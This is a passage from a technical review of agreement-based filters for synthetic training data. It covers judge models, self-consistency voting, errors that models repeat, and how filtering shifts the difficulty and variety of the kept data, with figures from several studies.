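Cheng and colleagues use entailment, a one-way test of whether one text follows from another. The test accepts vague answers, since "some tanks stand beside the quay" follows from "two tanks stand beside the quay." Requiring each answer to follow from the other fixes that, but it also rejects a correct answer only because it adds a true detail.

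A judge model can handle all of these cases and is the usual choice for free text, but it is typically too lenient. Lee and colleagues measured this on data for translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The data had 181 model-written pairs of a question and a query, of which people had judged 153 good and 28 bad. The counts below follow from the percentages Lee and colleagues report.

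| Filter | Good pairs kept, of 153 | Bad pairs kept, of 28 | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 28 | 85% |
| A larger model must reproduce the query within three tries | 15 | 2 | 88% |
| The generator, trained on its own data, must reproduce the query | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| A large judge model scores the pair | 146 | 20 | 88% |
| A small model trained to spot mismatches scores the pair | 142 | 8 | 95% |

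The larger model's filter and the judge reach the same kept accuracy, but the larger model's filter keeps 17 pairs and the judge keeps 166. The larger model's filter tests for agreement, and it discarded nine-tenths of the good pairs. This is probably because people can write the same database request in many ways, so a correct new query often looks different from the old one. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they graded a trained model by exact match. About a third of the answers marked wrong were acceptable.

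The judge let through 20 of the 28 bad pairs. The small trained model did best, but it needed about 9,000 training examples, which the researchers made by corrupting half of a set of matched pairs. They report each filter's results at the threshold that worked best on these same 181 pairs, so the small model would probably do a little worse on new data. Training such a model is still attractive for a developer who already has some trusted pairs, because wrong examples are easy to make.

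Adding a second judge may not help much. *PADMÉ* (2026) used two judge models to filter synthetic examples, each of which contained two attempts by an AI agent and a label for the better one. People then checked 150 of the labels. The first judge had rejected 36 of these examples, 22 of them with wrong labels. The second had rejected another 10, only 2 of them with wrong labels. The share of correct labels was 73.3% before filtering, 84.2% after the first judge and 84.6% after both. With only ten rejections, though, the second judge's true ratio of good to bad rejections could be quite different.

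### Tasks with no single answer

The voting filters don't work on open-ended requests, such as one for a poem or advice. For these, Yu and colleagues stored no answer and replaced the vote with a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate a response. They sampled several responses to each instruction and gave the instruction the lowest of their scores, because a vague or impossible instruction is likely to get at least one poor response. From every batch of 32 new instructions, they kept the one with the highest score.

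The filter had a modest effect. A model trained on the filtered instructions won 54.7% of comparisons on average, against 53.9% without the filter, and did better on one of the two benchmarks but slightly worse on the other. The same filter helped more with instructions that people had written, raising the win rate from 46.8% to 50.7%, perhaps because those instructions were messier. The reward model rates how good a response seems, so a fluent response with a false claim can still get a high score.

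Checking answers against a source can partly solve this problem. Two good summaries of a passage may share few sentences, but a judge can still check each claim in either one against the passage.

| Second answer | Extra cost per question | What it catches | Where it fails or cannot be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples from the same model | Four more responses for a five-way vote | Mistakes that vary between attempts, and many ill-posed questions | Mistakes that the model repeats; yes-or-no questions with a loose threshold; open-ended tasks |
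| Answer written with the question | Several later responses; the stored answer costs almost nothing | Varying mistakes, and stored answers that don't fit the question | Questions that arrive without an answer; stored answers written without reasoning; open-ended tasks |
| Answer from a different model | One or more responses from a second model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that the models share; cases where the only other model is much weaker; open-ended tasks |
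| Source, checked afterwards | One judge call | Claims that contradict the source | Fields without a suitable source; judges too weak to see the conflict. Open-ended tasks only if the response should stay within the source |
| Source, included in the prompt | A longer prompt | Nothing, but it prevents some errors | Fields without a suitable source |
| Reward-model scores | Several responses and a score for each | Instructions that tend to get poor responses | Usable on open-ended tasks, but doesn't check facts |

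## Wrong answers that agree with each other

In the invented set of 1,000 harbor questions, nearly all the wrong answers that survived the filter were ones the generator kept repeating. Real models also repeat their mistakes. Since 2025, several researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly by asking a model the same question many times and checking which wrong answers recur.

### Counting the errors that a model repeats

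Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define self-consistent errors strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They record the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word. If it is wrong, they sample 15 more answers with some randomness. The error is self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the greedy answer, in the sense that each implies it and is implied by it. Otherwise, the error is inconsistent.

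This definition leaves out many errors that would pass an ordinary filter. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer on 80% of its attempts. The chance that 15 samples in a row all give that answer is under 4%, so Tan's test would nearly always class the error as inconsistent. Yet the answer would get at least three out of five votes 94% of the time.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science exam questions and trivia. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or even slightly more. **A larger generator therefore makes fewer mistakes, but an agreement filter catches a smaller share of them.**

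They also tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, sorts them into groups with the same meaning and computes

entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the share of samples in group g. If ten samples all say that there are two tanks, the entropy is 0. If five say two and five say three, it is 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

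The usual score for such a detector, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The second result follows almost inevitably from the definition, because the entropy is 0 when all the samples agree, and no right answer can score lower. The results for other detectors are more informative. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors but only 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A filter that asks the generator to confirm its answer is therefore also weaker against errors the generator repeats.

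### Agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants sampled 50 answers to each question they ran. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a math competition with whole-number answers.

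Ding correlated the share of samples that gave the majority answer with whether that answer was right. The correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The link between agreement and accuracy was among the weakest for the full-size GPT-4.1, which also agreed with itself the most. On 77% of GPQA questions, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A filter with an 80% threshold would have raised the accuracy of its majority answers only from 48% to 52%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions and agreed with itself less.

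On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran it, although each had written their own prompt, so these errors were not just bad luck in one person's samples. Often only two or three participants had run it, though, and Ding cautions that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of questions. Both models tested chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its text, compared with 25% for an even spread. The sample is small, but a developer can easily guard against this by shuffling the options between attempts and comparing the text of the answers instead of the letters.

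Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared majority votes with single answers on each of the 198 GPQA questions, using 64 answers per question from each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The majority vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts will rarely choose the right answer. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a great deal on some questions. The average can therefore rise even when accuracy falls on most questions.

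The accuracy of filtered data depends on how often the model is right when most of its answers match. Where at least three-quarters of the 64 answers to a question matched, the majority answer was right 53% of the time for Qwen and 29% for Llama. Llama's figure is below its average over all the questions, so filtering would have made its data slightly worse. The figure comes from 35 questions and a model that does barely better than guessing, but it shows that agreement between a weak model's answers can be useless as a filter.

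### A favored mistake for each question

Wrong answers could match because the samples have something in common beyond the question, or because the question has one wrong answer that the model is especially likely to give. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using Ding's data.

For each question, they set aside one batch of 50 answers whose majority was wrong. They used the other batches to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated new batches by drawing 50 independent votes with those frequencies, kept the batches in which a wrong answer won, and compared their agreement with that of the batch they had set aside.

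The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. When repeated with five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests.

When a model favors one wrong answer, repeated samples behave much like rolls of a loaded die. They are independent but still mostly give the same result. Drawing more samples from the same prompt doesn't help, because it gives a more precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer but doesn't show which answer is correct.

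The unexplained agreement on AIME may come from differences between prompts. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let the model's preferences vary from batch to batch, their simulation produced more than enough agreement to account for it, and Ding's participants all wrote different prompts. The analysis can't show whether this accounts for the difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models, and it doesn't explain why a model makes some mistakes more often than others.

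### When the model reasons first

Many generators now write out their reasoning before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects wrong answers. The study used Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would have mixed the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training.

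The measure is a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n of the sampled answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six of eight answers to the harbor question are wrong, with four saying three tanks and two saying five. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.47. This is an estimate of c, the chance that two wrong answers match in the formula for kept accuracy, for answers sampled in a single form.

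Althoubi sampled eight answers to each question and averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong answers.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (math) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (math) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (math) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
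| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than off. The ten are not fully independent, since they come from two models and five tests. The models also get different questions wrong with reasoning on and off, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes made at least two errors. One comparison then had too few questions to use. In the other nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on.

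On the math tests, reasoning cut the number of different answers roughly in half. On the multiple-choice tests, the options were the same with and without reasoning, but reasoning concentrated the wrong answers on fewer of them. A preference for certain answer positions can't easily explain this, because the weights and the prompt were also the same.

Reasoning also reduces errors. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, because a vote is likely to pick a wrong answer on them. The share of such questions fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on.

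With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model's collisions on GPQA rose by about a fifth, while the share of questions at risk fell from 47.0% to 33.9%. Reasoning probably leaves fewer matching wrong answers in the data overall, but those that remain are harder to filter out. Agreement also separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with reasoning on. A developer should still let the generator reason, because it is right more often when it does.

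Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the admission exam for American law schools, sampling five answers to each question. Ku describes the strongest models' errors as deterministic, because these models typically chose the same wrong option all five times. On the most recent exam, which has 77 questions, voting among the five answers changed nothing for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1.

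Ku's counts on ten older exams, with 1,037 questions, don't fully support describing the models' errors as "deterministic". The five strongest models got about 142 first answers wrong between them, and voting corrected 68 of these, or nearly half. GPT-5's errors fell from about 28 to 10. Voting added less than two points to each model's score, mainly because these models had few errors to correct. The remaining errors survived the vote, which is still a serious problem for a filter.

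Two much smaller models gave five matching answers on only 35% and 45% of the questions, so a filter that required unanimity would discard more than half of their data.

### Pictures that break expectations

A vision-language model can answer from the picture or from what it learned in training about similar pictures. Both usually lead to the same answer, so researchers have to alter familiar objects to tell which one the model used.

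Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used image generators to make realistic pictures of birds with a third leg, mammals with a fifth leg and the Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. They also changed flags, chessboards and other familiar designs, and people checked every image. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, then answered questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question correctly on the original images, but only 17% on the altered ones and 1% on birds with three legs.

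About 83% of the models' answers on the altered images were wrong, and about 76% of all answers were the expected ones, such as two legs for a bird. Roughly nine in ten wrong answers were therefore the expected one. Two wrong answers from such a model to the same question would match at least 80% of the time.

An agreement filter would be useless here. If a short and a long answer were each right 17% of the time, independently of each other, about 60% of the pairs would pass, and only 5% of those would be right. If the two answers were always right or wrong together, about 20% of the kept answers would be right, hardly better than before filtering. These figures are rough because the averages cover quite different tasks, but no reasonable adjustment would make the filter useful.

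The short and long answers would agree because the same expectation affects both. Suppose the generator has learned that harbors of a certain size have two fuel tanks, and a photograph shows three. The short answer is "Two." The long answer describes the expected scene, with two fuel tanks beside the quay, so both answers miss the third tank.

Vo and colleagues give some evidence that the mistake persists when the question changes. They worded the counting question in two ways and also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", which the models struggled with too. Adding the subject's name to the image lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. This matters for generators that read captions, because a caption may name the subject without mentioning what is unusual about it.

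Expectation isn't the only cause of counting errors. *CounterCount* (2026), another test that sets typical counts against what an image shows, notes that models can miscount even when they attend to the right objects. These mistakes may vary more between attempts, in which case a filter would catch more of them.

Similar models from different families can also share an expectation. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) introduces test questions about videos that show the opposite of what general knowledge suggests. Several families of models confidently gave the same wrong answer.

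In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered questions about images without receiving the images. On all three benchmarks, it scored higher when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing than when the prompt said so and asked for a guess. Two matching answers about an image therefore don't prove that the model used it.

Altered images are a harsh test, since most birds do have two legs and the expected answer is usually right. But specialist data is often meant to teach a model to recognize exceptions, such as a lesion on a scan or a flooded field in a satellite image. In these cases the expected answer would be wrong and would probably pass the filter.

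### From repeated samples to short and long answers

In most of these studies, a model answers the same question repeatedly in a single form. None compares short answers with long ones, so any conclusion drawn from them about style agreement is an inference.

The best support for that inference comes from finance. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions from professional exams and financial reports. They rewrote each question in up to ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering its options or adding irrelevant text, and scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1.

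Of the 2,014 wrong results, 60% had a score of at least 0.8. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every version of the question. That share was 100% when only the order of the options changed, 80% for translations and 69% for paraphrases. The effect of changing the answer's length on these errors is untested.

In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step made it more accurate, so the form of the response can change the answer. An immediate short answer and a conclusion reached through reasoning may well differ more than two samples of the same kind. If so, a filter that compared them would catch more errors than these studies suggest. But Cheng's generator writes the short answer first, then writes the long one with that answer still in its context, so the two are less likely to differ.

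These studies are also limited by the age of their models, which mostly date from before 2026, apart from GPT 5.5. Tan's results suggest that scaling up does not remove repeated errors, but they cover only models with at most 72 billion parameters.

No study appears to have counted how many wrong answers survive a filter that compares short and long answers. The closest work, by ul Islam and colleagues, graded both forms but did not check whether two wrong answers were the same. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) offers a possible starting point for images. It pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones and asks yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions about them. Checking how often a model gives the same wrong answer in all three forms would come close to providing that count.

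### What agreement is still worth

The evidence mostly supports the view that, for a developer without an answer key, a weak signal is better than none. The table treats the results of Ding, Bahuguna, and Zhang, Gondara and Novikova as if they were filters. Accuracy before filtering is the share of all questions the model got right, using the majority answer for the models that voted.

| Model and test | Agreement required | Yield | Accuracy before | Kept accuracy |
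|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 80% of 50 answers | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA | 80% of 50 answers | 59% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, GPQA | 80% of 50 answers | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 80% of 50 answers | 77% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 75% of 64 answers | 30% | 37% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 75% of 64 answers | 18% | 31% | 29% |
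| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Score of 0.8 across rewordings | 90% | 91% | 94% |

Filtering raised accuracy in every row except Llama's, by between 3 and 16 points. The small gain on the finance questions cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. GPQA is an unusually hard case for a filter because its writers made the wrong options plausible.

Asking the model to judge its own answers did no better than measuring agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's rating of its confidence and 0.19 for its verdict on whether its answer was true. The sample is too small to rank the three methods.

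Consistency can also help during training. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) trains a vision-language model on signals from its own consistency. The hallucination rate on AMBER, which tests whether models describe things that aren't in the image, fell from 36.4% to 10.3%.

So filtering by agreement is usually better than not filtering, but the developer should not treat the kept pairs as checked. In the finance study, raising the required score from 0.8 to a perfect 1.0 reduced the share of results that were both consistent and wrong only from 5.2% to 5.1%. **A stricter threshold does almost nothing about errors that the model always repeats.**

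### Remedies with evidence behind them

The most direct remedy is to take the second answer from a different family of models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. By that measure, comparing answers with a second model's would catch most of the errors that repeated sampling misses.

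Ren and Chandra compared the two strategies. They ranked answers about videos from most to least trustworthy and measured the error rate among the answers a developer would keep at each cut-off. Using answers from other model families reduced this error measure by 14% on one test and 18% on another. Showing the same model four versions of the video, including one with the frames in reverse order, reduced it by less than 2%.

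Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items. Both models were wrong on 282 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors had been independent. On 159 of the 282, both were consistently wrong. The expected 45 implies that each model was wrong on roughly 440 items, so when one failed, the other also failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

Ding found the same thing on a small scale. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 10 of 14. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

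These findings could both be true. Llama-3.1-70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B and probably gives correct answers to many of the factual questions that the smaller model gets wrong. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are closer in ability and tend to get the same questions wrong. Adding a model from a second family is therefore likely to help most when the generator is a small open model, as in Cheng's pipeline, and the second model is much stronger.

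Step-by-step reasoning is worth adding even with a single model. In Ding's comparison for GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the accuracy of the kept answers from 61% to 72%, while the yield stayed at 59%. For a filter like Cheng's, this suggests having the generator reason before it gives a short answer.

Images allow some further checks. When Vo and colleagues masked the background of the altered pictures, accuracy rose by 21 points, nearly doubling, perhaps because the surroundings had prompted the expected answer. Asking the question about a cropped image could expose some answers that agree only because both reflect what the model expected to see. A developer can also ask the question with no image. If the answer stays the same, the agreement is weak evidence about the picture. Benchmark builders already do this to remove questions that don't need an image. The check will also remove some correct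 pairs, although a model learns little about reading images from questions it can answer without one.

Giving more weight to confident answers does not seem to help. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five tests, 280 combinations in all, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Bahuguna's results suggest this may be because Qwen was as confident in answers that contradicted the majority as in its other answers, so its confidence could not be used to tell which to trust. Even when it contradicted the majority, it typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option.

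A trained checker can do better, but it needs labeled examples. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal activity to spot wrong answers. They then added a second probe that read another model's activity while that model processed the same answer. On self-consistent errors, the combination improved AUROC in every comparison, by 0.05 to 0.10 when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Of four second models tested, the two with at least 70 billion parameters helped more than the two with 3 billion, regardless of model family.

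Ku tried a different kind of checker with a small reasoning model. The checker learned to score the quality of reasoning from 209 law exam questions with official explanations of why each option was right or wrong. Choosing the best-scored of five answers got 64% of the 77 test questions right, compared with 56% for a majority vote, a difference of only six questions. But in the nine cases where the checker succeeded and the vote failed, it had picked an answer that only one or two of the five samples gave, which an agreement filter would have thrown away.

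## What the filter throws away and whether training benefits

An agreement filter removes wrong answers, but it also removes some kinds of correct answer more than others. It discards nearly all open-ended requests, most hard questions and sometimes most examples of one kind of answer. The remaining data can therefore be more accurate but less varied. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, training on the more accurate answers made little difference to the model's performance or made it worse.

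### Which good data disappears

Open-ended requests fail both a vote and Cheng's filter at any threshold. A developer who wants poems, summaries or advice in the data has to set those requests aside before filtering and check them some other way.

The filter removes hard questions more gradually. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, the filter keeps a question if at least three of five sampled answers match, and wrong answers are too scattered for any three to match.

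| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each attempt is right | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Questions written | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Questions kept | 397 | 205 | 49 |

Every answer the filter kept is correct, but hard questions fell from 30% of the data before filtering to less than 8% afterwards. The loss shows up only in the totals, because the filter worked as intended on each question.

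A filter can also discard most of one class of answer. Stoisser and colleagues filtered Gemini's predictions of whether a gene's activity rises, falls or stays the same. They compared keeping the best-scoring tenth of all answers with keeping the best-scoring tenth of each class.

| Data | Accuracy | Share of unchanged genes labeled "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 22% | 19% |
| Random tenth | 22% | 19% |
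| Best tenth overall | 16% | 6% |
| Best tenth of each answer | 25% | 19% |

Filtering across all the answers together made the data worse than no filter. Stoisser and colleagues explain that this kind of filtering tends to under-represent minority classes. In the table, however, the under-represented class is "no change," even though most genes don't respond in reality and one would expect the minority classes to be the genes that rise or fall.

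The two fit together if "no change" was rare among the generator's answers. When Gemini answered "no change," it was right 93% of the time, but it gave that answer for only 19% of the genes that really were unchanged. It must therefore have said "no change" on at most 0.19 ÷ 0.93 of the questions, or about a fifth. After filtering across all answers, the same calculation gives at most 7%. A filter acts on how often the generator gives an answer and how sure it sounds, so **the class at risk is the one that the generator seldom gives with confidence, even if it is common in the world.**

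Filtering within each answer avoids this loss, but it keeps the generator's proportions, which can be far from the true ones. The paper's main table gives the full set's accuracy as 42%. The two tables differ only on "no change," so comparisons are safer within one table than across them.

Filtering within each answer helped the trained model. It found 55% of the genes whose activity fell, compared with 21% for a model trained on all the predictions. Its overall accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for Gemini, which had written its training data. Stoisser and colleagues did not report a model trained on the best tenth overall, so the effect of that mistake after training is unknown.

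### Measuring the loss

A developer can measure variety before and after filtering with little extra work. The simplest measure is yield by group. Sort the generated pairs by task type, topic or answer, and divide the number kept in each group by the number generated. Then

new share of a group = old share × (yield of the group ÷ overall yield)

Filtering reduced the share of items testing clarity in a sample from *PADMÉ*. In each item, the researchers had instructed an AI agent to do better in one attempt than in the other on friendliness, clarity or solving a customer's problem. Two judge models rejected the item if either preferred the attempt that was meant to be worse. People checked 150 items, 50 for each quality. The judges kept 69% of these overall, with 42 for friendliness, 36 for problem-solving and 26 for clarity, so clarity's share fell from 33% to 25%.

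Topic entropy condenses all the shares into one number:

entropy = −Σ s(t) log s(t)

Here s(t) is the share of topic t. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of topics, which is 3 when three topics have equal shares. For the *PADMÉ* items, this number falls only from 3.0 to 2.9, although the filter removed nearly half of the clarity items. Entropy is a useful summary, but it can change little even when the yield by group shows an obvious loss.

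Both measures require someone to list the topics, but embedding spread does not. It is the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of examples, where eᵢ is the embedding of example i and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Losing a small topic barely changes this average, so it is safer to group the embeddings into clusters before filtering and then calculate the yield of each cluster.

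Difficulty needs a separate measure, usually the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a question that are right. The generator is a poor choice of model for this test because the filter keeps questions on which its attempts agree, so filtering will almost always raise its pass rate. A better choice is the model that will be trained on the data, tested before that training, because its pass rate then shows how much it still has to learn.

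Without an answer key, a developer needs a substitute. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, used two to choose questions for a reasoning dataset. They either asked a model to rate each question's difficulty or had a model answer it and took a longer response as a sign of greater difficulty.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much help an ordinary model needs. They cut a reasoning model's solution into stages, showed the ordinary model longer and longer openings, and recorded the shortest one from which it reached the right answer. About 36% of their 1,000 problems needed no help, 26% needed a short opening, and the ordinary model failed on 38% even when shown much of the solution. The method requires known answers, and the measure is noisy because on most problems a longer opening sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

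Cheng and colleagues compared the variety of their filtered data with that of rival datasets, but they published no variety score for the data before filtering, so it is unclear how much variety the filter removed.

### Evidence that the loss can be small

The *PADMÉ* study offers some evidence that filtering can keep hard cases as well as easy ones. Its annotators rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). After filtering, average confidence rose only from 1.49 to 1.51, although the labels had become much more accurate. If the judges had kept mainly obvious cases, confidence should have risen more.

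This is a weak test, though. The judges rejected few items, and the researchers estimate that the test would have missed a difference in confidence of less than about 0.20. Other figures suggest that easy cases did pass more often. The judges passed 72% of the generated items when one attempt was meant to be good and the other bad, compared with 53% when one was meant to be bad and the other acceptable.

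The researchers reduced the filter's losses by generating a new item for each rejected combination of task and quality, up to twice. This filled 89% of the planned combinations instead of 68%. The success rate fell with each attempt, from 68% to 45% to 36%, so later attempts needed more generated items for each one kept. The final dataset has 355 items on friendliness and 316 on clarity, out of 375 planned for each. A developer with a target for each group can do the same, but each retry also gives wrong answers another chance to pass the filter.

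A filter can also select for variety directly. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a model to spot claims that a document does not support. A larger model wrote a verdict and an explanation for each claim, and the researchers dropped examples whose verdict contradicted the known label. They argue this check alone can keep too many easy examples.

They therefore added a test of broad usefulness. They clustered the examples by embedding and used the most central example of each cluster as a probe. A candidate example stayed in the data only if seeing it made the model more confident of the right verdict on at least half of the probes. A third rule removed unhelpful explanations, and the three rules together cut 52,000 examples to 28,000.

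Leaving out the variety rule lowered the trained model's average score over 12 tasks from 86.4 to 85.0 and raised the standard deviation across tasks from 4.6 to 6.4. Leaving out the label check instead lowered the average more, to 83.5. Clean labels and variety both helped, but this label check compared verdicts with known answers, which an agreement filter does not have.

### Dropping the easy questions too

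A two-sided filter discards questions on which the answers disagree too much and also those on which they all agree, because training on questions the generator never gets wrong is thought to bring little benefit. Microsoft's technical report on its phi-4 model (December 2024) describes such a filter. The team sampled several answers to each question, then dropped the question as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or ambiguous if they were entirely inconsistent.

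Applied to the 1,000 invented questions, a rule that keeps a question only if exactly three or four of five answers match would keep 160 easy, 181 medium and 48 hard ones. Medium questions become the largest group. Hard questions rise from under 8% of the data to about 12%, but that is still far below their original 30%, and the filter keeps no more of them than before. **Dropping easy questions changes the proportions without recovering any hard ones.**

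Unlike a stricter threshold, a two-sided filter removes mistakes that the generator makes on every attempt, because it drops unanimous answers. But unanimous answers are usually more accurate than divided ones, as they were on Liu and colleagues' science questions, so dropping them raises the overall share of errors in the remaining data.

Fan and colleagues used easy questions to shorten a reasoning model's reasoning. If the ordinary model could solve a problem without help, they trained the reasoning model to answer it directly, without a long solution. Whether to drop easy questions therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to learn.

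### Clean answers against hard questions

Guha and colleagues tested how much answer filtering improves a model. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong open reasoning model, write 63,200 solutions in each of three fields, with 16 solutions per question. One filter used GPT-4o-mini to find the solutions that gave the most common answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 31,600 filtered solutions, 31,600 random ones and the full set, and averaged the scores over eight tests in math, code and science.

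| Training data | Code | Math | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers, 31,600 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Random selection, 31,600 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| All solutions, 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |

The random selection is the fair comparison for the vote because it is the same size. Compared with it, the vote gained 1.5 points on code and lost 0.6 on math and 0.8 on science. The paper's standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5, so differences below about 1.3 points could be chance, and only the gain on code is larger than that, by a small margin. Training on everything also matched or beat nearly all the other filters, and Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline.

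Choosing harder questions helped much more. Selecting code questions by their difficulty rating gave an average score of 43.0, compared with 39.7 for random questions. Selecting by response length raised the average from 35.2 to 41.9 on math and from 33.8 to 35.9 on science.

The majority filter may even have worked against this. It removes individual solutions, so an easy question might keep all 16 and a hard one only five or six. The hard question then appears less often in the training data.

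These results come from a strong generator, which probably answered most of the questions correctly and so left fewer errors for a vote to remove. The advice to seek out hard questions also depends on a generator that can answer them. An 8-billion-parameter model like Cheng's would get many more wrong, and a developer who chose its hardest questions would collect a lot of mistakes.

### When a vote beat the answer key

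Filtering by majority vote worked better than filtering with an answer key in an experiment by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*. They were training an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge which of two responses to an image is better. For each question with a short answer, the model wrote 16 responses. The researchers paired the majority answer, as the better one, with a randomly chosen different answer, as the worse one. They used the pair only if at least five responses were identical.

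The model then judged each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and wrote out its reasons. The researchers kept the reasons only if it preferred the intended answer both times, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. In a second version, they used the dataset's answer key to choose the better answer. Judges trained on pairs built by voting were better by 8.6% on reasoning questions and 9.5% on questions about images.

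The advantage of the voted data came partly from having more training data, since more of the voted pairs passed the judging step. When Lin and colleagues cut the voted data to the size of the other set, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. To explain the remaining advantage, they suggest that a judge may prefer the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, so a correct label does not guarantee sound reasoning.

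That is true of both sets, so it cannot explain why one trained better judges. A more likely cause is the rule about five identical responses, which the paper describes only for the voting version. With an answer key, a pair could come from a question that the model got right once in 16 attempts. If the model then picks the right answer when judging that pair, it may just be lucky, and its reasons may be worthless. Applying the five-response rule to both sets would test this.

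More pairs may also have survived because a model asked to judge two answers will probably favor the one it would have given itself, which is usually the majority answer. The voted pairs would then pass more easily even when the majority was wrong. Lin and colleagues do not report how often that happened. Their result shows that a vote can make good training data for a judge, but not that wrong labels are harmless or that the same would hold for a model that answers questions.

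### Training on wrong solutions

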